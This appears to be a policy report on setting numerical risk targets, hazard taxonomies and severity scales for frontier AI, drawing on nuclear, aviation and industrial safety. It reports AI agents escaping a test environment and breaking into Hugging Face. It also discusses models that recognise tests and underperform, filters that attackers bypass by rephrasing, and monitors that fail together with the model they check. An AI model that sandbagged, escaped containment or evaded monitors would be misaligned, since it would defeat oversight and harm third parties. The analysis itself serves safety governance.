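This figure is the limit for each type of failure separately, although *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) presents it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equal to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. For all of an aircraft's systems together, the target is one accident in about 1,140 years of flight. That target excludes crashes with other causes, such as pilot error.

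Manufacturers can claim such low rates because they use backups. If each of two independent devices fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires more than this arithmetic. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It uses its numbers only to supplement engineering judgement.

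### Britain's Health and Safety Executive: two limits and a duty

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out one scheme for many industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

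Suppose that each of 100 workers at a chemical plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. This is within the limit, but it amounts to one death every fifty years on average. A new gas detector that lasts twenty years would halve the risk, saving 0.2 lives on average over that time. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The company would have to buy the detector if it cost £300,000, and probably even if it cost £500,000, since that isn't grossly more than the benefit, but it could refuse if the detector cost £50 million.

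The American nuclear advisers had proposed a similar scheme in 1980, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a spending rule. The rule would have required plants to spend up to $1 million to prevent each delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent each early death. The commission left its own cost-benefit rule out of the 1986 policy, but such a rule answers the objection that companies will do just enough to meet a numerical limit.

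### IEC 61508: how reliable a safeguard has to be

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown. Its users first decide how often they can tolerate an accident, then work out how reliable the safeguard must be. The standard groups these reliability requirements into four safety integrity levels.

| Integrity level | Chance that a rarely used safeguard fails when needed | Dangerous failures per hour for a safeguard in constant use |
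|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A tank of flammable liquid might have ordinary controls that let the liquid rise too high once every ten years. If the company can tolerate an overflow only once in 5,000 years, the automatic shutdown may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, so it must meet level 2. Engineers can check this by testing the sensors and valves regularly and recording how often they fail.

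### The structure they share

In all four systems, someone decides how much harm is tolerable, and engineers then turn that decision into targets for things they can examine.

| System | Tolerable harm | Target for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | At most 0.1% added to neighbours' risk of death from accidents or cancer | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 and large early release below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
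| Aviation | One serious accident from aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours | One per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure |
| HSE | Yearly risk of death below 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and lower where practicable | Derived by each company for its own site |
| IEC 61508 | Tolerable accident rate, chosen by the user | An integrity level for each safeguard |

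A British chemical plant can take its limit on deaths from the HSE and then use IEC 61508 to set the required reliability of its shutdown system. Such derivations can rest on rough assumptions. Aviation regulators, for example, assumed a round figure of a hundred possible catastrophic failures per aircraft. But because they published their steps, a critic who thinks there are a thousand can calculate that the limit for each should be ten times stricter. Most thresholds in AI developers' frameworks lack such a derivation.

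### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

Records from thousands of similar hydraulic pumps show how often one wears out. Software doesn't wear out but goes wrong whenever conditions trigger a mistake in it, and nobody can know how often that will happen for a mistake that nobody has found. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures. A mistake in the design or code is an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Testing can't establish this rate either, because proving a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take an impossible number of hours.

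Regulators instead look at how the manufacturer developed the software, and they demand more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, a program is Level A if its malfunction could be catastrophic. Its developers must trace the code to written requirements, test the logic of every decision in it and have independent people check much of the work. Level A does not assign the program a failure rate, and engineers may not use the level as a substitute for one in their safety calculations. IEC 61508 similarly sets numerical targets for random hardware faults but prescribes development methods for software.

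AI developers can copy parts of this process, such as independent review and strict control over changes, but not yet the tracing of code to requirements. A reviewer of flight software can find the lines that carry out each requirement. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, and nobody can trace each behaviour the developer wants to the parameters that produce it. A rigorous process is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an autopilot.

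### How far the method transfers to AI

Campos and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the same structure. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would derive capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables an attacker to damage critical infrastructure. They pair each capability threshold with a measurable threshold for how well safeguards must work once a model reaches it. A developer that cannot meet the safeguard threshold would have to stop development.

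Experts would estimate the missing numbers. For instance, a panel might estimate which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Results on a test built from such tasks would indicate real-world risk, unlike results on most AI benchmarks.

The 10% figure, which is only an illustration, would allow about one successful attack on infrastructure every ten years. The nuclear benchmark, applied to a hundred reactors, would allow one damaged core in a century, and most of those accidents should not lead to a large release. Someone who proposed 10% as an actual limit would have to explain why society should accept more risk from AI than from nuclear power.

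Such targets are harder to apply to language models in practice because the models are less predictable than reactors. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most of the ways their systems fail. General-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Jackson and colleagues describe an adapted method, by Wisakanto and others, that searches systematically through a model's abilities, knowledge and access for routes to harm. It produces a band of risk with its assumptions written down, instead of a single probability. Developers can still compare this band with a limit if they use its upper end.

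The NRC adopted its safety goals while acknowledging a lack of experience with severe accidents, so the shortage of accident data is a less serious objection to numerical targets for AI than it may seem. However, the NRC could base its estimates on records of how often ordinary parts failed, and AI developers have only some of the equivalent records. They can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but not how often a novice who receives an answer produces a working pathogen. Cybercrime is a better candidate for early targets because attacks are common enough to count.

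AI models also change much faster than aircraft, which fly for decades. OpenAI released a model at its High cyber level in April 2026 and had one at the Critical level by September. The amount of harm that society tolerates need not change, but every few months developers would have to revise the tests and capability thresholds derived from it, whereas the engineering targets for a reactor can stay in place for years.

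### Hazards that fight back

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a more serious difficulty, which is that in mature industries the system being assessed cannot actively subvert the assessment. A reactor runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a capable AI model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, so its score sets only a lower limit on what it can do. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series but gives only the writers' own views.

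Human attackers cause a similar problem. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events it covers. In 1980, the nuclear advisers listed sabotage among the reasons nobody could confidently show a meltdown rate far below 1 in 10,000. Yet deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers AI frameworks address.

A valve that sticks at random 1% of the time will fail in about 1% of emergencies, but a filter that misses 1% of phrasings can fail far more often, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request and then reuse whatever works. This problem applies to xAI's refusal target. Collman and colleagues warn that a defence covering 99% of the weak points may stop only 1% of attacks.

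This also makes it harder to calculate how much a backup safeguard helps. Suppose a model's refusal training fails once in 100 attempts, and so does the monitoring system that checks its answers. If the two fail independently, an attacker gets past both once in 10,000 attempts. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model, a trick that gets past one may well get past the other. AI developers could borrow the FAA's rule and count two safeguards as one until they have shown that the safeguards fail independently.

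### Who would set the numbers?

The NRC and the FAA can impose requirements on companies that don't want them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the risk limit for AI too. Campos and colleagues agree, and want regulators to do so through a democratic process. Existing international standards for AI risk offer limited help because they mainly address narrow systems, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

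Even a regulator can rely on the company it regulates to check safety. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the company had misjudged how quickly pilots would respond to a fault. Congress then told the FAA to emphasize documenting failures and pilots' response times more. A target for AI would depend on similar assumptions about people, and someone other than the developer would need to check them.

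### What the two sides disagree about

Collman and colleagues reject current AI safety practice more thoroughly than Campos and colleagues do, but they still want developers to publish estimates of the total risk they impose, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that tests miss a danger, and the residual risk they will accept, with the reasoning behind each. They argue that even a guess is better than leaving the uncertainty unstated. Collman and colleagues expect honest figures to show that the work should stop, whereas Campos and colleagues hope such figures will help developers keep the risk within a tolerable limit.

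They also stress that the possible harm from AI has no clear upper bound. A bridge collapse can kill only a limited number of people, but leading AI developers themselves discuss the risk of human extinction. This makes it much harder to show that a developer has met a target, but it doesn't prevent anyone from setting one. Since extinction would kill everyone, a yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 would expose each member of the public to more risk than the HSE's limit allows. A society that gave extra weight to losing everyone at once would want a much lower figure.

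No calculation available today could show convincingly that a developer had stayed below such a limit. The nuclear precedent suggests using the number more modestly, to judge whether the rules on testing, security and release are strict enough. But nuclear regulators could accept uncertain estimates partly because they also required containment buildings, emergency plans and safety margins. Campos and colleagues concede that frontier AI has few safeguards against its most consequential risks, so there is much less to limit the harm if an AI developer's estimate is wrong.

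## Which hazards would a common list have to cover?

Nuclear engineers can compare two reactors' rates of core damage because they agree on what counts as a damaged core. AI developers have no such agreement about the events they want to prevent. Suppose a model breaks into another firm's network during a test. One developer might record this as a cyberattack and another as a loss of control. The two could then adopt the same limit on cyberattacks but report different totals for identical events. A common target therefore needs a hazard taxonomy, an agreed list of hazard categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each.

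### What a hazard list has to do

A common list used to set safety targets has to separate hazards from harms. If "cyberattack" and "damage to power supplies" are both categories, an assessor will double-count an attack that causes a blackout. Listing the attack as the hazard and the blackout as its harm avoids this. Each category also needs a unit of harm, such as deaths for biological weapons or money lost for cyberattacks, because nobody can set a limit on harm without one.

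Even with careful definitions, some events will fit two categories, so the list needs rules for overlaps. It also needs a place for unforeseen hazards. When the editors redraw a category, they have to reclassify earlier incidents too. Otherwise, cyber incidents might appear to fall only because some are now counted in another category.

Aviation has used a list of this kind for more than twenty years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of American officials and industry, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, set up a joint team to write common categories for accidents and incidents. One category covers aircraft that fly into the ground while the crew still has control, and another covers loss of control in flight. Under the team's notes, investigators should classify a crash as loss of control if the crew lost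 control before the impact.

When one event leads to another, investigators can record both, so an engine failure that ends in a loss of control goes under both categories. Analysts counting deaths can still assign each crash a single principal category to avoid counting anyone twice. The list also has one category for events that fit nowhere else and another for events about which too little is known. The categories describe what happened, not who was to blame, so investigators can often choose one before establishing the cause.

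The aviation team could draw on a long record of crashes. A list for frontier AI must also cover catastrophes that have never happened, so its editors will have to define some categories from imagined scenarios.

### The existing lists

Several groups have written lists of AI hazards, for different purposes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed side by side the categories in five developers' frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, surveyed its members' practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The European Union's code of practice, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess.

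Two other lists are much broader. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined 65 earlier classifications into a database of 1,612 risks, usually called the MIT AI Risk Repository. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, listed twelve hazards for AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots.

| List | Purpose | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Decide when a model needs stronger safeguards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations under study |
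| OpenAI (April 2025) | Same | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; other areas, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological, under research |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Same | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
| Meta (July 2025) | Same | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
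| xAI (August 2025) | Same | Malicious use; loss of control |
| Frontier Model Forum | Describe which risks belong in such frameworks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; advanced cyber threats; advanced autonomous behaviour |
| EU code of practice | Give developers a way to comply with the AI Act | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
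| MIT AI Risk Repository | Provide a common reference for research and policy | 7 domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination to AI system failures |
| AILuminate | Test how chatbots answer hazardous requests | 12, including violent crime, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons |

The broad lists are useful for checking whether a shorter list has left something out, but they can't support targets for catastrophic risk on their own. The MIT repository puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm into one subdomain, so a single limit for that subdomain would have to cover both a stolen database and an engineered pathogen. A separate subdomain for dangerous capabilities also mentions weapons and hacking. Other entries, such as "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics", are conditions that make many harms more likely, so nobody could count their victims separately.

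The repository's percentages measure how often earlier documents listed each kind of risk, not how likely or severe that risk is. Slattery and colleagues found that 8% of the recorded risks concern exposure to toxic content and 3% concern interactions between several AI systems. On average, each document mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains.

AILuminate, by contrast, does produce measurements: its testers send a chatbot a large set of prompts and count the unacceptable answers. But an answer that repeats a textbook fact about a nerve agent can count as one failure, the same as an answer that solves a hard production problem. A low failure rate suggests that a chatbot is fit for public use, but it doesn't measure how much the chatbot would help a determined group build a weapon.

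The EU code comes closest to the structure that targets need. It lists kinds of harm, such as harm to public health or public security, separately from sources of risk, such as a model's hacking ability or its access to tools. The four specified risks connect the sources to the harms. The code says that the kinds of harm overlap, but it gives no rule for classifying an event that fits more than one of the specified risks.

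### How hazards get onto developers' lists

According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety frameworks are most valuable for risks with four features. The model must add to the danger from existing tools, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible way for the harm to occur, and the harm must be sudden or potentially irreversible. These criteria keep a framework focused, because applying the strictest procedures to minor problems such as rude answers would leave a company less time for severe risks such as pathogens.

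Two of the criteria work poorly in a common list. The first is marginal risk, which counts a hazard only when a model adds to what is already available. This brings back the "boiling frog" problem, and a hazard can drop off the list once several rivals sell models with the same ability. Marginal risk is more useful for comparing models within a category than for deciding whether to list the category. The second, the requirement for sudden or irreversible harm, tends to exclude damage that builds up over years, such as a loss of trust in elections.

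OpenAI also requires a hazard to be measurable. This makes sense for a document full of thresholds, but hazards that nobody has designed a test for can be just as dangerous. A common list could include them without a numerical target and set a date by which someone must propose a measure.

Companies rarely explain why their frameworks leave out certain risks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found that most companies monitor two to four risk areas. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but do not show how the excluded risks fail to meet them.

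### The agreed core

Of the core hazards, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks have the strongest agreement. All five developers in the table cover them in some form, as do the Frontier Model Forum and the EU code. The agreement is still loose, because the Forum reports only that each of its members includes risks from at least two of its three areas, and Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold.

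Loss of control also belongs in the core, but sources use the term differently. The EU code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI tracks it partly through a test of dishonesty, and Stelling and colleagues count automated AI research as an example of it. Meta's framework does not treat it as one of its most urgent outcomes. The EU definition would suit a common list best, because an investigator can check whether operators tried to stop a model and failed. Dishonesty and automated AI research could then be recorded as possible causes.

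### Manipulation

Regulators and companies disagree most clearly about harmful manipulation. The EU code requires signatories to assess it, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for it, but it is not among the Frontier Model Forum's areas of consensus. Anthropic considered including persuasive AI in its 2025 policy but, after consulting experts, judged it "not yet sufficiently understood."

A hazard list without clear version numbers can confuse people, as OpenAI's case shows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) includes harmful persuasion among the areas that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. Harmful persuasion is missing from the Future of Life Institute's summary of the April 2025 version, so the article was probably describing the original 2023 version.

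The main difficulty with manipulation is deciding what to count as harm. The EU definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes someone's mind, but teachers and honest campaigners change minds too. The harm depends on deception and on what people then do, which is much harder to count. A common list should include manipulation because the EU already requires developers to assess it, but for now the target would have to measure something narrow, such as the share of people whom a model tricks into handing over a password in a controlled trial.

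### Automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a category for models that can do or greatly accelerate AI research. The EU code lists this ability as one of many possible sources of risk. The Frontier Model Forum includes it under autonomous behaviour because rapid self-improvement could leave less time to deal with other risks and outpace the institutions meant to govern them.

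By that account, automated research mainly multiplies other hazards. It doesn't kill anyone directly, but it could bring forward the date when a model can design a pathogen or escape its operators. If a list gave automated research its own death toll, assessors would count deaths from such a pathogen twice, once there and again under biological weapons.

There is still a strong case for keeping automated research on the list. If research suddenly became five times faster, a developer that waited for the effects to show up in its biological tests might have only weeks to respond. The sensible solution is to give automated research its own trigger, based on research speed, but no separate harm limit. Developers would then count any resulting harm under the hazard that directly caused it.

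### Radiological and nuclear weapons

The term "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" (CBRN) groups hazards that have little in common technically. Of these, Meta tracks only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI has placed nuclear and radiological risks in a research category. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explicitly rejects them because it considers studies of their likelihood methodologically immature.

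Cohere's argument gives reason to be uncertain about how large the risk is, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A better argument for treating nuclear weapons separately is that building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can provide, whereas someone who wants to grow a pathogen may need advice more than rare materials.

For measurement, it would be better to split CBRN into four categories. If a test had 25 questions on each weapon type and a model answered 20 of the biological questions and none of the others, its combined score would be only 20%, despite a biological score of 80%. Developers could test less extensively for radiological and nuclear hazards until there is evidence that models help attackers with the hardest steps.

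### Concentration of power

The EU code gives concentration of power as an example of a risk that developers should consider when compiling their lists, but it isn't one of the four they must always assess. The MIT repository puts it in the same subdomain as the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which 41% of the documents discuss. None of the five developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison has a category for concentration of power.

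Concentration of power has no accepted unit of measurement. People also disagree politically about when power becomes excessive, whereas nearly everyone agrees that an epidemic is bad. Companies have another reason to leave this hazard out, since the organisation gaining power might be the developer itself. It would therefore be unwise to let developers define this hazard in particular. A common list could name it and require outsiders to review it, even though no one can yet set a numerical limit.

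### Harm before release

A company can cause harm with a model it has never sold. Its staff may use the model to write code or run experiments, and the model may act outside its instructions while they test it. OpenAI now relies on different safeguards at each stage. It confines models to closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during employee use, and also has to guard against misuse by large numbers of customers after release.

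Most writers have concentrated on the period after release. Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks in their database arise after deployment and only 13% before it. The EU code covers the whole life of a model, but it requires a full assessment only before the developer puts the model on the market and under certain conditions afterwards. During development, lighter tests are enough unless the results show that more is needed.

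Internal use is a stage at which any hazard can occur, so a separate category for it would overlap with all the others. Adding a field to each entry to record whether the event happened in training, testing, employee use or public use would be better. Analysts could then see, for example, whether cyber incidents were falling after release but rising in the laboratory.

### From categories to scenarios

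"Cyber offence" is still too broad to measure, since it includes both a teenager defacing a website and a state shutting down a power grid. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others for breaking a category down by actor, target and method of attack (vector), and then selecting representative scenarios.

In the hospital example, the actor is a criminal group, the target is a regional hospital, and the method is to steal a staff password and then encrypt the patient records. Given these details, testers can build a similar network and measure how often the model completes each step. The same model might succeed half as often against a bank with better defences, so that would be a separate scenario with its own result.

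Some of the necessary definitions already exist. The EU code describes the outside attackers that a developer's own security should withstand: roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, and who have attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. A list of cyber scenarios could use this description for one of its attackers. Meta's framework clearly specifies a target, a corporate network whose software is all up to date and which requires more than a password to log in.

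Analysts can classify the method of attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use at each step of a cyberattack. If two companies label their tests using the same catalogue, they can see whether their models perform poorly at the same step. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control. xAI has identified five critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it hasn't combined them into full scenarios.

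Five kinds of actor, ten kinds of target and eight methods combine into 400 scenarios, far more than anyone could test properly. If a developer models only the twenty that seem most dangerous and adds up their risks, the total omits the risk from the other 380. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues warned that many current estimates may therefore be only lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a developer has exceeded a limit, but not that it has stayed within one. A developer that claims to be below the limit would have to publish the scenarios it left out and allow for their risk.

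### The Hugging Face attack under three lists

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test shows how much the choice of list matters. The model behind the agents was unreleased, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The table shows the attack's most likely classification under three of the lists, based on their definitions.

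| List | Likeliest category | Others that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity | Long-range autonomy |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control | Cyber offence |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | Cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; security vulnerabilities |

OpenAI's framework has an obvious category for a break-in, but its levels rate models' capabilities, not incidents. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, took no part in the July attack, according to a company statement quoted by Help Net Security. OpenAI therefore had not given that rating to the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a count of Critical ratings would miss the attack.

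In the EU code, cyber offence means "enabling" large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious people to carry out. No malicious customer was directing OpenAI's agents, so loss of control seems the better fit. But an official might think control is lost only if people cannot regain it. That official would have to file the attack under cyber offence, or under neither category if it seemed too small to count as "large-scale".

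The MIT repository codes causes separately from subjects, and its causal codes are more useful here. An AI system caused the event, which happened before deployment. Intent is harder to code because the repository defines an intentional outcome as one expected in the pursuit of a goal. The agents may have expected the outcome, but OpenAI did not. The subject categories are less helpful because the attack fits at least four subdomains, and the repository lists cyberattacks under malicious actors, although no person set out to do harm.

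Aviation's rules would mostly settle how to classify this incident. The agents first escaped from their environment and then broke into a network, so an investigator would record a loss of control followed by a cyberattack. The loss of control would be the principal category, because without it there would have been no attack on a real company. The event would appear in the counts for both hazards but only once in the overall total, with a note that it happened during testing. The closed test environment was a safeguard, so the investigator would record its failure separately from the hazards.

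If developers had to record the attack as both a cyber incident and a loss of control, it would count toward a limit on either, and they would have no reason to choose the more flattering label. Otherwise, under a limit on cyber incidents alone, OpenAI could call the attack a loss of control and report no cyber incidents.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored between 0% and 10% for identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new hazards, and NVIDIA mentions tests for "emerging risks". No company describes a process designed to discover new categories of hazard or commits to updating its risk models with what its red-teamers find.

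The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with holding workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and with designing new assessments if they find any. This conflicts with the finding by Stelling and colleagues that no company has such a process. The two may differ because Stelling and colleagues' criterion emphasises open-ended testing of the model, whereas a workshop can take place without any testing. A developer should use both methods, because experts can imagine how a known ability might lead to disaster, while testers may find an ability that the experts didn't know about.

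The EU code requires signatories to run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. When listing risks, they must also consider serious incidents and near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Considering near misses would have been useful in July, because a model that probes the edge of its test environment without escaping is a near miss for loss of control.

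The method by Wisakanto and others is a more systematic way to search for hazards. Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors trace possible harms forward from each of a model's abilities, and also work backward from each kind of damage to the abilities it would require. They examine what the model does badly as well as what it does well, because a model that misjudges medical doses can be dangerous. Assessors are therefore less likely to look only at hazards already in the news, but they can still miss an ability that isn't on their chart.

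The Frontier Model Forum suggests using its four criteria to decide whether a possible new hazard belongs in a framework. One criterion, a credible route to extreme harm, could be hard to meet because a newly discovered hazard will often have little evidence behind it. A provisional category would give researchers time to look for that evidence before the developer has to either set full thresholds or leave the hazard out.

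Nobody can set a meaningful limit on the risk from unknown hazards, but a common standard could set targets for how developers search for them. It might require a fixed number of days of open-ended testing for each new model, by people who are free to pursue anything odd they notice. It should also copy aviation's category for events that fit nowhere else and have someone review those events regularly. For example, the standard could oblige its editors to propose a new category if three similar incidents ended up there within a year.

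## How could the severity of AI hazards be graded on one scale?

Developers who agree on hazard categories may still disagree about how severe each case is. The same category covers a cyberattack that loses one shop a day's sales and one that leaves a region without power for a month. With a shared severity scale, developers could match their safeguards to the danger, and outsiders could compare a cyber hazard with a biological one.

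Public bodies in several countries now want something like a common severity scale. The British parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten regulatory gaps, the first of which is the need to define harms and acceptable risks. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks.

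### Models, weaknesses and incidents

A severity level can describe a model, a weakness in its safeguards, or an incident. In the hospital example, a model able to shut down hospital networks would get a high level for its potential to do harm, even if nobody had ever misused it. A trick that bypassed the model's refusals would reveal a weakness in its safeguards, and an actual shutdown would be an incident.

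These levels can differ widely. Engineers may repair a serious weakness before anyone exploits it, and the July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody even though the agents had escaped from a closed test environment. Readers are likely to confuse the levels, because OpenAI uses "Critical" to describe a model's abilities, while the Frontier Model Forum now uses it to describe a weakness in safeguards.

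In October 2026, three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An event doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into those actions. The agencies also define near misses and recommend severity scoring for organisations that train or test agents.

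### Four older scales

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the effects of an accident could reach. An accident could have significant effects beyond the site in Category 1, across the site in Category 2, and only close to where it happens in Category 3. For most facilities, staff find the category by adding up the radioactive material in the building. Under the 1992 version of the department's standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in Category 3 and 900 grams put it in Category 2. Staff give no credit for filters or alarms at this stage.

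Biosafety levels 1 to 4, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health, are sets of laboratory precautions. Scientists choose a level without a formula, by considering how a germ spreads, how ill it makes people, what they plan to do with it and whether a treatment exists. For example, a laboratory can test blood samples for HIV at level 2, but should use level 3 to grow the virus in large volumes.

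The International Nuclear Event Scale grades events from 0 to 7, and each step up is roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Assessors separately rate the effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety layers, and the event gets the highest of these ratings. An event that hurts nobody can still reach level 3 if no safety layers remained. Because the scale stops at 7, Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material.

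The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a score from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much this would harm the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. The base score leaves out how many attackers are trying, so it measures severity rather than risk.

An AI scale could grade incidents, including near misses, as the event scale does, and weaknesses as CVSS does. The Department of Energy's method would be the most objective way to grade models, but it relies on physical quantities such as grams of plutonium, from which physicists can calculate the radiation dose that people downwind would receive in a release. Nobody can yet calculate the harm a model could cause from its score on a hacking test, and computing power is an even worse guide. The first levels for models would therefore have to rest on expert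 judgement, as biosafety levels do.

A model would also need a separate level for each hazard, because different hazards call for different safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

### The harm lines already written

California's SB 53 has the most influential definition of catastrophe. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature originally set the casualty threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 people, but the amended act follows California. So does *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill.

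Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same numbers for a different purpose. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed a near-term risk of harm on that scale. California uses the numbers to determine which risks a developer must assess and plan for, and a threshold that suits that purpose won't necessarily suit a decision to stop a release.

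OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's. If "thousands" of people killed or gravely injured means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's in people and 200 times in dollars.

Many disasters could exceed California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's if a model contributed to them. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate, ten times California's figure and a twentieth of OpenAI's.

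The legal wording complicates the comparison. California's SB 53 counts damage to property or loss of it, whereas OpenAI counts any economic damage. Much of NotPetya's $10 billion cost was lost business, so lawyers could argue over how much of it would qualify under SB 53. The law's "single incident" rule could also exclude a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each, despite their $5 billion total. SB 53 covers a cyberattack by a model only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal gang directed at every step might not count under that heading.

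The table places these lines on an illustrative scale with tenfold steps, like those of the nuclear event scale. An event gets the higher of its two ratings.

| Level | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Where existing lines fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Near misses |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | Up to $100 million | |
| 2 | 6 to 50 | $100 million to $1 billion | |
| 3 | 51 to 500 | $1 billion to $10 billion | California's lines mark the start of this level |
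| 4 | 501 to 5,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion | OpenAI's line for people |
| 5 | 5,001 to 50,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | OpenAI's line for money |

The scale would have to extend above level 5. COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as a comparison for new biological weapons, killed at least seven million people, which would put it at level 8. If the scale stopped at level 5, COVID-19 would get the same rating as a disaster that killed 6,000.

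The lower levels matter because the incidents that leading developers have disclosed so far caused no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts. All of them would fall below level 3, so a scale that started at California's threshold would include none of them. Rating failed safeguards separately, as nuclear assessors do, would also help, because the Hugging Face attack would look trivial if only its victims were counted.

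### Converting deaths into money

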